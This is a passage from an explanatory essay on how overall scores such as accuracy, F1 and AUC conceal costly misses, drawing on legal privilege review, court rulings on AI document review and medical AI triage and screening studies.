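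These tests predate today's language models, which can follow a long email chain and work out why someone wrote to a lawyer. The newer models probably do better than the older classifiers, but the published evidence is mostly about relevance rather than privilege. In a 2026 law-journal study, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared Relativity's aiR for Review with human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a real matter. The prepublication version reported 89% recall and 85% precision for relevance, while the final version reports 83.9% and 84.7%. Results on sorting documents by issue were more mixed. In another relevance test, Relativity reported that its tool needed about 18 hours of lawyers' time, compared with 1,123 hours for an older method.

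No one appears to have published a recall figure for a language model on privileged documents. Relativity says in its documentation that its privilege tool favours recall and warns users to expect it to flag too much. Arnold & Porter also found that it flagged too much. The firm estimated that the tool cut costs by 75% compared with a full human review, but did not report how many privileged documents it missed. The saving is hard to value without that number, because a tool can always save money by passing more documents unread.

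Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a preview of legal tools for its Quick workspace on 30 November 2026 and told reporters that the tools could help assess privilege. Robinson (2026) reports in *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures* that neither AWS nor its partner Epiq gave an accuracy or error rate for privilege assessment. AWS said that lawyers would still decide whether a document is privileged, and it advises in its user guide against relying on preview features for critical work.

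People who sell and use these tools also treat privilege decisions as risky. ComplexDiscovery's *Defensible by Design* (2026) reports on an industry panel sponsored by the e-discovery company HaystackID. The moderator said AI had moved "from theoretical to proven" in privilege work, but the panel considered it low-risk only for drafting the descriptions in a privilege log. The panel said lawyers who use AI to decide what is privileged should test it on samples and measure its recall and precision.

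### The elusion test

Lawyers usually check for misses with an elusion test, also called a null-set test. They draw a random sample of the documents that the software did not flag as privileged, read them and count the privileged ones. If they find 5 in a sample of 1,000, the estimated elusion rate is 0.5%.

Reviewer B, who misses half of the privileged documents, would typically get this result. A low rate may mean only that privileged documents were rare to begin with.

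An elusion test becomes much more useful when lawyers convert the rate into a number of documents and compare it with the number caught:

estimated recall = privileged documents caught ÷ (privileged documents caught + elusion rate × documents passed)

Reviewer B passes 99,000 documents, so its elusion rate implies about 500 misses. B caught another 500, so its estimated recall is 50%. Reviewer A passes 98,100 documents with an elusion rate of about 0.05%, which implies about 50 misses. A caught 950, so its estimated recall is 95%. A random sample of 1,000 passed documents would contain about five privileged ones for B and usually none or one for A, so lawyers need a much larger sample to measure A's recall with any confidence.

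The same weakness appears in the real matters. The keyword lists in matters B and C both had 94.7% recall, but the elusion rate was 2.6% in B and 0.45% in C. Judged by elusion alone, the list in matter C looks almost six times better, although it missed the same share of the privileged documents and far more of them in total.

The 2010 task in effect included an elusion test of all five searches combined. Together, the searches left 398,233 messages unflagged. In a sample of 3,275 of these, 44 were privileged, a rate of only 1.3%. That rate implies about 5,350 misses among all the unflagged messages, more than a quarter of the privileged messages in the collection.

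The result also depended on who checked the sample. The first reviewers had marked 59 messages in it as privileged, which would have implied about 7,200 misses. A senior lawyer's corrections reduced the count to 44, and this net change of 15 decisions lowered the estimate by about 1,800 messages.

### What courts ask of AI review

Courts have begun to rule on how much a party must reveal about its AI review, but the two main rulings from 2026 concern only relevance. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on 30 June by a federal court in northern California, LinkedIn used 25 search terms to narrow the collection. It then let Relativity's aiR make the final relevance decisions, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs wanted the court to forbid the keyword filter and to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates and other measures of error.

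The court refused both requests. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, explain that LinkedIn had already disclosed what an earlier order in the case required. To get more, the plaintiffs had to identify a specific deficiency in what they had received. The judge indicated that a complaint about the search terms being too narrow might have justified concern, but the plaintiffs had not made one. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) says the decision treats language models like earlier forms of technology-assisted review, and advises parties who want error figures to negotiate for them before discovery begins.

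Requiring a specific deficiency limits expensive disputes about the review process, but the opponent may struggle to identify one because it sees only the documents it receives. An elusion estimate is one of the few figures that could show how many relevant documents are missing.

Two days later, another judge in the same district required more disclosure in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*. After the FTC objected to the scope of Uber's document production, the judge ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked as not relevant, so that the FTC could see what the software had learned from. That case involved technology-assisted review, and Berman and colleagues note that courts were already divided over how much a party must disclose about such review.

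These rulings may not apply easily to privilege. An opponent has a reason to demand error figures when software misses relevant documents, because it loses evidence, but it has little reason to complain when software misses privileged documents, because it receives material it should not have. It is more likely to object to documents wrongly withheld as privileged, which it can challenge through the privilege log. A court also could not simply order the withholding party to hand over a sample of those documents, because that would reveal what the privilege protects.

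As a result, no outsider may check a party's misses until the party asks for a document back. Unless a court order protects it, the party must then show that it took reasonable steps, which Arena failed to do in *McDermott*. Quinn Emanuel recommends keeping a record of the software version, every draft of the prompt, the test results and the lawyers who supervised the review. But lawyers may want to keep their prompts confidential as work product, and Berman and colleagues warn that if a party describes them in a sworn statement, it could face a claim that it waived that protection. A party could therefore have to choose between keeping its prompts secret and proving that it used the software carefully.

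## How does an overall score hide the costly errors?

Even if AWS had published an accuracy figure for its privilege tool, lawyers could not have used it to work out how many privileged documents the tool misses. An overall score combines misses, false alarms and correct decisions into one number, so very different combinations of them can produce the same score.

The simplest problem is a low base rate. Reviewer C hands over every document and still scores 99%, because only 1,000 of the 100,000 are privileged. If only 10 were privileged, C would score 99.99%. A reviewer who catches 950 of the 1,000 privileged documents but wrongly withholds 2,000 harmless ones scores only 97.95%, yet does less harm overall than C if one miss is worse than about 2.1 false alarms.

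Accuracy can also mislead when the two classes are about the same size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, used data on 894 women with ovarian tumours, of whom 434 had cancer. The ADNEX model estimated each woman's probability of cancer. Surgeons often choose more extensive surgery when this probability is at least 10%, a threshold that counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The model's probabilities were too low on average, so the researchers corrected them and kept the threshold at 10%.

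| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 20 | about 7 |
| False alarms | 164 | about 269 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| Total error cost (false alarm = 1, miss = 9) | 344 | about 332 |

The correction avoided about 13 missed cancers and slightly reduced the total cost, but accuracy fell by ten percentage points because of the extra false alarms. The researchers fitted the correction to the same 894 women, so the corrected model might do worse elsewhere.

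### F1

Evaluators often use F1 when the class they are looking for is rare. F1 combines precision and recall, and it gives no credit for harmless documents correctly passed:

F1 = (2 × items caught) ÷ (2 × items caught + misses + false alarms)

Reviewer C catches nothing and has an F1 of 0, while Reviewer A has an F1 of 0.655. But F1 weights misses and false alarms equally. A Reviewer D who misses 300 privileged documents and wrongly withholds 437 harmless ones would also have an F1 of 0.655, despite handing over six times as many privileged documents as A. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, A's errors are as bad as 5,950 false alarms and D's are as bad as 30,437.

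A miss lowers F1 more than a false alarm does, because it also reduces the number of items caught. D has 250 more misses than A and 513 fewer false alarms, and the two changes cancel out in F1. One miss therefore counts as much as about two false alarms here.

How much worse F1 treats a miss than a false alarm depends on the quality of the system. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for a calibrated system, the threshold that gives the highest F1 is half of that F1. A system whose best F1 is 0.9 should flag documents with more than a 45% chance of being privileged, which implies that a miss is 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If its best F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 10% and a miss is nine times as bad. Yet missing a privileged memo does the client the same harm in both cases. The threshold also can't exceed 50%, so F1 is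 a poor guide when false alarms are worse than misses.

F1 also depends on which class the evaluator chooses as the target. If the task were to find harmless documents, the same decisions by Reviewer A would score 0.995. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures by two criteria: whether a measure gives its best expected score to the correct probabilities, and whether it either leaves out error costs or accounts for them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both, and the journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), repeats this finding.

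### The area under the ROC curve

Accuracy and F1 describe a system at one threshold, while the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve covers every threshold. It plots recall against the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items that the system flags. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen privileged document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a system that separates the two classes perfectly and 0.5 for one that guesses.

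A lawyer has to choose a threshold to use the system, although calculating the AUC doesn't require one. Suppose two systems, X and Y, score the 100,000 documents, and one miss is as bad as 280 false alarms, as in the earlier clawback example. The figures are invented, and the curves join a few points with straight lines.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recall when it flags 1% of harmless documents | 90% | 5% |
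| Recall when it flags 20% of harmless documents | 92% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.945 | 0.900 |
| Misses at its cheapest threshold | 100 | 0 |
| False alarms at its cheapest threshold | 990 | 19,800 |
| Total error cost at that threshold | 28,990 | 19,800 |

X has the higher AUC, but its errors cost almost 50% more than Y's. X's AUC advantage comes entirely from thresholds at which the systems flag less than about 18% of the harmless documents. The AUC includes these thresholds even though no lawyer with this cost ratio would run Y at them, because Y misses many privileged documents there.

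In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold, and recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers compared four models, none of which ranked women's risk well. The highest AUC was 0.606. Another model, which they had tuned to a 2% threshold, had an AUC of 0.591, but its average error cost within the recommended range was about a fifth lower than that of the model with the highest AUC.

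Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, made a more fundamental objection. He showed that AUC averages the cost of errors over many cost ratios, and that the weight on each ratio depends on the scores the classifier produces. AUC can therefore assign different costs to the same mistake when different classifiers make it. Hand compared this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on their heights. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defended AUC as a coherent overall measure. Even if they are right, the lawyer choosing between X and Y needs to know the cost at one ratio, or over a narrow range.

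AUC is meant to measure how well a model ranks cases, so Van Calster and colleagues see no reason to call it misleading. They recommend reporting it with measures of calibration and clinical benefit, and add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. This seems fair. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 both before and after the correction that avoided 13 missed cancers, because the correction did not change how the patients were ranked. Dividing every probability by 100 would also leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for surgery.

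### Averages that conceal a weak group

A system can also do well on average while failing on one kind of case. Medical imaging researchers call this hidden stratification when the data do not identify those cases as a group.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model built to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without.

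About 80% of the collapsed lung cases in the test were patients who already had a drain, so these patients dominated the overall result. The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a clue, so it scored best on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. A miss matters more for untreated patients, because a collapsed lung can kill them.

The same researchers looked at a model for hip fractures that had an AUC of 0.994 and a recall of 98.1%, but its recall was only 91.1% for fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. These made up 13% of the 643 fractures but about 7 of the 12 fractures the model missed.

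An evaluator can calculate separate results for each group, but only after identifying the groups. Specialists can label the groups in advance, or look for patterns in the mistakes as the radiologist did. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried software that sorted the images into clusters. It partly separated the patients with drains from those without, but it did not separate the images usefully in a different set of X-rays.

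*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures do not always match the patient information developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that checking results by recorded categories can't reveal failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image.

Overall recall can hide the same problem in privilege review. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 privileged documents come from a small law firm that a system does not recognise, and the system misses all 40. If it catches 950 of the other 960, its overall recall is still 95%, the same as Reviewer A's. The client could lose privilege over all its communications with that firm, and nobody could tell from the overall figure.

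### Errors of different severity

Most tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong, so a slightly wrong date counts as much as an invented court case. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tried to measure how serious each error was. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had other language models score each answer from 0 to 4. A correct answer scored 0, an answer built around a wrong central claim scored 3, and one that confidently invented much of its content scored 4.

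Wang used a slope borrowed from earthquake research to estimate how quickly each model's errors became rarer as they became more severe. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes, according to scores based on human judgement. With scores from the language models alone, the number was 31.

The study's main example is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers about 59% of the time, and DeepSeek's slope suggested that more of its errors were severe. But by Wang's own counts, DeepSeek made 4,261 major errors (those scoring 3 or more) per million questions, and Ministral made 4,260. At a slightly lower cut-off of 2.5, Ministral made more.

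Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B are a clearer example. Llama had an error rate of 60.7% and Qwen had one of 59.2%, but Llama made 9,750 major errors per million questions and Qwen made 3,252. An evaluator who looked only at the error rate would consider the models nearly equal, although Llama made major errors about three times as often. The major-error rates come from about 39 and 13 answers out of roughly 4,000 for each model, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

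Other results of the study are fragile. The slopes use a different severity cut-off for each model, and Wang's finding that larger models have relatively more severe errors reverses when he uses the same cut-off for all of them. The ranking of the models largely disappears when the nine-step scale is reduced to five steps. A manual check of 340 answers that had scored 2 found that about a third deserved a much lower score. Three human raters agreed well with one another on a sample of 519 answers, and their ratings ranked the models much as the automatic scores did. But the study has a single author and covers no reasoning models or closed commercial ones. Some questions were designed to provoke invented answers, so the error rates are probably much higher than in normal use.

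A more general reason to be careful with automatic severity scores is that language models can judge severity differently from people. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 students and several language models to rate picture descriptions that each contained one mistake. The students considered the wrong colour of clothing much worse than the wrong age, while most of the models rated the two about equally. The study was small and its task narrow, but language models may disagree with people even more about the severity of a lawsuit or harm to a patient.

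### One answer per question

Wang ran each question through each model once, using a setting that makes the answers as repeatable as possible. Language models often run with some randomness, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a dangerous one another time.

Two models can both score 99% on a test of 1,000 questions, one because it always fails the same 10 questions and the other because it has a 1% chance of failing any question each time it is asked. A single run can't distinguish them. If people ask the second model the same question 100 times, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even if it answered that question correctly in the test.

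This matters most when one failure is enough to do the damage. Suppose a company has 30 copies of a privileged memo in different employees' mailboxes, and a system judges each copy separately with a 5% chance of a miss. If the misses are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one copy reaches the opponent, even though the system's average recall on these copies is 95%. Averaging the results of several test runs gives a better estimate of recall, but it does not reveal this risk unless the evaluator also reports how often at least one run failed.

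### The case for overall scores

Overall scores let people compare many systems quickly, and different researchers get the same result from the same data. They are also less affected by chance than counts of rare errors, and they seem to avoid arguments about how bad each error is. Hand criticises AUC but accepts that it has several of these advantages. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for two-class systems at two of the conferences.

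The argument about disputed weights is the least convincing, because accuracy already weights both kinds of error equally. Flores and colleagues prove that accuracy is equivalent to expected cost with equal weights. Hand argues that people usually choose equal weights for convenience, without considering the problem itself.

Other scores contain prices too. Balanced accuracy, for example, is the average of recall and the share of harmless items correctly passed.

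| Score | Price of one miss, in false alarms, for 1,000 privileged documents in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 |
| F1 | about 2 when F1 is 0.655, and more when F1 is lower |
| Balanced accuracy | 99, because there are 99 harmless documents for each privileged one |
| AUC | a mixture of prices that depends on the system's own scores |

None of these implied cost ratios is based on the harm the errors do. Balanced accuracy might happen to suit a task whose actual cost ratio is near 99, but the ratio it implies would fall to 9 if a tenth of the documents were privileged, even though each disclosure would do the same damage.

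Disagreement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm is not a good reason to use accuracy. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to treating a miss as 19 times and 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which is outside the range the clinicians suggested.

Accuracy depends on the base rate, so it is only safe to compare accuracy figures from sets with similar base rates.

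The statistical argument is stronger. A random sample of 1,000 documents from the example would contain only about 10 privileged ones. For Reviewer A, the typical sampling error would be about 0.3 percentage points for accuracy and about 7 for recall. Accuracy is more stable because it also counts the harmless documents, which make up 99% of the sample but don't help measure how many privileged documents A misses. Estimating recall precisely requires more privileged documents in the test.

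## What do medical tests of AI show about dangerous misses?

Trauma care has long accepted more over-triage (judging a patient's case more urgent than it is) than under-triage (judging it less urgent than it is). The American College of Surgeons, which sets standards for US trauma centres, has traditionally advised trauma systems to keep under-triage to 5% or less and to accept over-triage of 25–35%. These limits cap how often each error may happen, but they don't measure how much harm either one does.

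People who ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital are also asking for triage, and no nurse or doctor checks the answer before they act on it.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health advice to the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, for a total of 60 short written cases, or vignettes. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as lab results and vital signs.

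The researchers ran each vignette in 16 variants. They changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Each message told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had already decided which level was right. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and for the other half they accepted only one. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives these results for the vignettes with a single right answer:

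| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | not possible | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | not possible |

In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It also gave overly urgent advice in 83 of the 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home. Most of those errors would have led to an unnecessary appointment, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

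The missed emergencies would have been hard to see in an overall score. ChatGPT Health was 80% accurate on the 60 reference vignettes, which describe a white man with no reassuring relative and no trouble getting care. Across all 960 responses, it was right about 81% of the time. If it had given correct advice in all 64 emergency responses, that figure would have risen by only 3.4 percentage points.

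The overall figure also includes many easy questions. In 24 of the 60 vignettes, the physicians accepted either "within 24–48 hours" or "go to the emergency department now" as correct. ChatGPT Health got almost all of these right, but it chose the slower option 73% of the time.

Measurements reduced over-triage of patients who could have stayed at home from 95% to 34%, presumably because normal results are reassuring. In emergencies, under-triage was slightly higher with measurements (56%) than without them (47%), but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

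### How much of the result came from the test

The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, which described two patients. One had an asthma attack that four doses from an inhaler had only partly relieved. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health often identified the warning signs but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

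Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these cases in the main test would have lowered the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The researchers concluded that the system recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. That is plausible, but the conclusion is based on only two patients.

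Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 reference vignettes. They first used the original wording. A language model then rewrote each case as a patient might put it, and a physician checked that the medical facts and the urgency had not changed. The models answered the rewritten messages either in their own words or with a single letter. The table shows how often each system failed to send the patient straight to the emergency department.

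| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
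| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 to 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The results are ranges because two language models judged the free-form answers and sometimes disagreed. When the researchers kept the original wording and removed only the instructions about how to answer, the under-triage rate was 35%.

The free answers were less dangerous than the 50% suggests. The models typically told the asthma patient to be seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. They told the ketoacidosis patient without lab results to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The four-level scale has no option for "today", so the judges recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours", which counts as a miss. About 60% of all the free answers similarly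 depended on something the patient had yet to check or report.

In an earlier experiment with a different description of the asthma attack, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 free answers. GPT-5.2 chose it in 4 of 25 letter answers and recommended it in all 25 free answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded from this work that the format, "not model capability", caused the failures. They withdrew that broader claim after the second experiment, because the measured results were slightly worse when the models answered freely.

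They also question whether the asthma case was an emergency. The physician who checked their results did not think the patient had to go to the emergency department immediately, but the three who had set the original answers did, citing clinical guidelines. So most of the 33 misses depend on a judgement that doctors dispute, much as senior lawyers disagree about which emails are privileged.

### What survives

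The evidence does not support the claim that AI misses half of all emergencies. That figure came from two patients. For the same rewritten messages, the rate in other models was 21% when they answered with a single letter and 50% when they answered freely.

The test format probably did not cause some of ChatGPT Health's failures. Given lab results that met the criteria for ketoacidosis, it recommended waiting for a doctor's appointment in 5 of 16 responses, sometimes after correctly naming the condition. The six other models recommended the emergency department for this patient every time, in every format. According to the researchers' log, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may partly explain the errors. All 16 variants contained the same medical facts, so the patient's safety depended on irrelevant details or on chance.

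The researchers also found that ChatGPT Health responded inconsistently to suicidal thoughts. It can display a banner with a link to a US crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal lab results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. Across seven such patients, each described with and without measurements, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models rather than the ChatGPT Health product, so their criticism doesn't affect this finding.

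OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The objection is fair because the test forbids questions, but results in real use could be better or worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, and they recommend tests in which it asks them and receives scripted answers. Neither study can show which effect is larger.

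Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three such models on patients' questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 150 responses, 50 of them to high-risk cases.

| Model | Under-triage, all responses | Under-triage, high-risk cases | Severe under-triage, high-risk cases |
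|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 10% |

All three models did worse on the high-risk cases than they did on average. These rates are based on few responses, since 8% of 50 is only four. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji says the decisive test will be real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still have the advantage.

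### What AI advice to doctors leaves out

Doctors also ask AI open-ended questions, such as what to do next for a patient with a puzzling rash. An answer may be correct in every sentence and still omit the one test the patient needs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that counts these omissions. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and was heavily revised in July 2026.

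NOHARM contains 100 cases based on questions Stanford doctors sent electronically to specialists. The researchers asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions in each case and condensed the results into 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

An action rated 7 or higher is one the doctor should take, so leaving it out is an error of omission. An action rated 3 or lower is one the doctor should avoid, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 are neutral. Errors are more severe the further the action's rating is from the middle of the scale. For example, leaving out an action rated 7 could cause mild harm, while leaving out one rated 9 could cause severe harm. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians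 rated it severe.

A language model reads each AI system's free-text plan and matches it to the rated actions. Its decisions agreed with those of physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

The revised version focused on 20 general language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

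The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing, the medical equivalent of Reviewer C, who hands over every document. In NOHARM, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, which was worse than any of the AI systems.

That baseline also makes the worst results look worse. Leaving something out could cause severe harm in only 37 of the 100 cases, because the other 63 had no action that all three physicians considered vital. If about four-fifths of the worst system's severe failures were omissions, it left out something vital in roughly half of those 37 cases. Like an elusion rate, the share of all cases with severe failures looks low partly because many cases had nothing vital to miss.

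Some of these omissions may matter less than their ratings suggest. Many involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Asking for more complete answers improved the general models' scores, so the omissions were partly due to how much the models wrote. An omission also harms the patient only if the doctor treats the answer as a complete plan. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the errors as potential harm.

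NOHARM may also be too lenient towards excessive advice. The physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, not financial cost, so an unnecessary but harmless blood test carried little or no penalty. A health system that had to pay for those tests might prefer a model that recommends fewer of them.

### How NOHARM weights the errors

The main score in the revised version is an F1 score that gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. This corrects one fault of ordinary F1, because forgetting a vital test now lowers the score far more than forgetting a minor one. But the weights depend only on severity, so the F1 formula still determines how much an omission counts relative to an equally severe wrong action. The omission counts roughly 1.3 times as much for a system scoring about 86%, and three times as much for one scoring 50%.

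Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* sets an explicit penalty of 7 points for each seriously ill patient whom a model does not refer on the basis of a serious condition. The penalty still applies if the model flags only a harmless condition in that patient.

The December version of NOHARM scored safety, completeness and restraint separately. Its safety scores had only a moderate correlation, about 0.6, with results on tests of medical knowledge and general ability, which leaves more than half of the variation in safety unexplained. A hospital therefore can't use test results to choose the safest model, although a model with very poor results is probably a bad choice.

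Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, reported on the July results but said that 76.6% of harmful errors were omissions, which is the December version's figure. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who co-chairs Doximity's physician review programme, told Lazarus that errors of omission "need to be brought as close to zero as possible". Doximity's AI tool did well in the test.

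### The race for the top score

Companies now use NOHARM in their advertising. ARISE, the Stanford and Harvard research network behind the benchmark, explains how companies enter the leaderboard in its *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. A company gives the organisers access to its system, and the organisers send the system the cases and review the results before publishing them. ARISE keeps some cases secret so that companies can't train their models on the answers.

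AMBOSS announced in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that its LiSA tool ranked first, with a score of 86.15%, and had the lowest rate of potential severe harm, at 2.9%. On 29 November, the medical website Medscape claimed a score of 88.6% for its own model in a press release, which PMLiVE published as *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*. The release listed the best competing scores as 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0%.

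These rankings deserve little weight, because Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe-harm rates among the four clinical tools they tested. OpenEvidence, a competitor of Doximity, also complained to Lazarus that a sound study would not let AI systems with perfect memories ask for "re-tests". Wu and colleagues did check for memorisation, by deliberately training two models on the public cases. Both models then did almost perfectly on those cases but not on the secret ones, and none of the benchmarked systems showed this pattern.

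### When the doctor drops the AI's advice

Wu and colleagues also tested whether AI helps doctors make fewer of these errors. They recruited 101 US physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases the physicians could use only conventional sources, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. They varied the order of the conditions so that practice would not favour any one of them.

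The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below leading models alone. Some did not use the AI. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the AI's answers, because physicians and AI tended to overlook different things.

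A test of the AI alone would have credited it with catching those items, even though they never reached the final plan. Some physicians may have had good reasons to ignore a suggestion. A scoring system that rewards completeness will also favour an AI that writes long lists. The study measured written plans, so it can't show whether any patient would have been better off.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

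Researchers can compare two breast cancer screening methods by what later happens to the women, which written cases do not allow. If radiologists miss a tumour, it may cause symptoms before the woman's next appointment, and her doctors will then find it. Researchers use these cases, called interval cancers, to make the comparison. Some interval cancers grew after the screening or were invisible at the time, so not all are misses.

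The MASAI trial in Sweden used this measure to test AI in a working screening programme. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

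The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether AI increased interval cancers by more than 20%. It showed that AI did not, but it did not show that AI reduced them. The groups differed by only 11 women, and the results are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Although the trial was large, it recorded fewer than 200 interval cancers, the errors it was designed to count.

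Most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, so it may overstate the reduction in misses. Some of the women with these extra cancers probably benefited from earlier treatment. Others may have had slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed them, and finding those tumours was closer to a harmful false alarm than to an avoided miss. Longer follow-up could help to separate these two groups.

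The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, which matters where radiologists are scarce. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not show how many cancers the AI would miss if it cleared low-risk women by itself.

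## Why is the balance of costs different in security?

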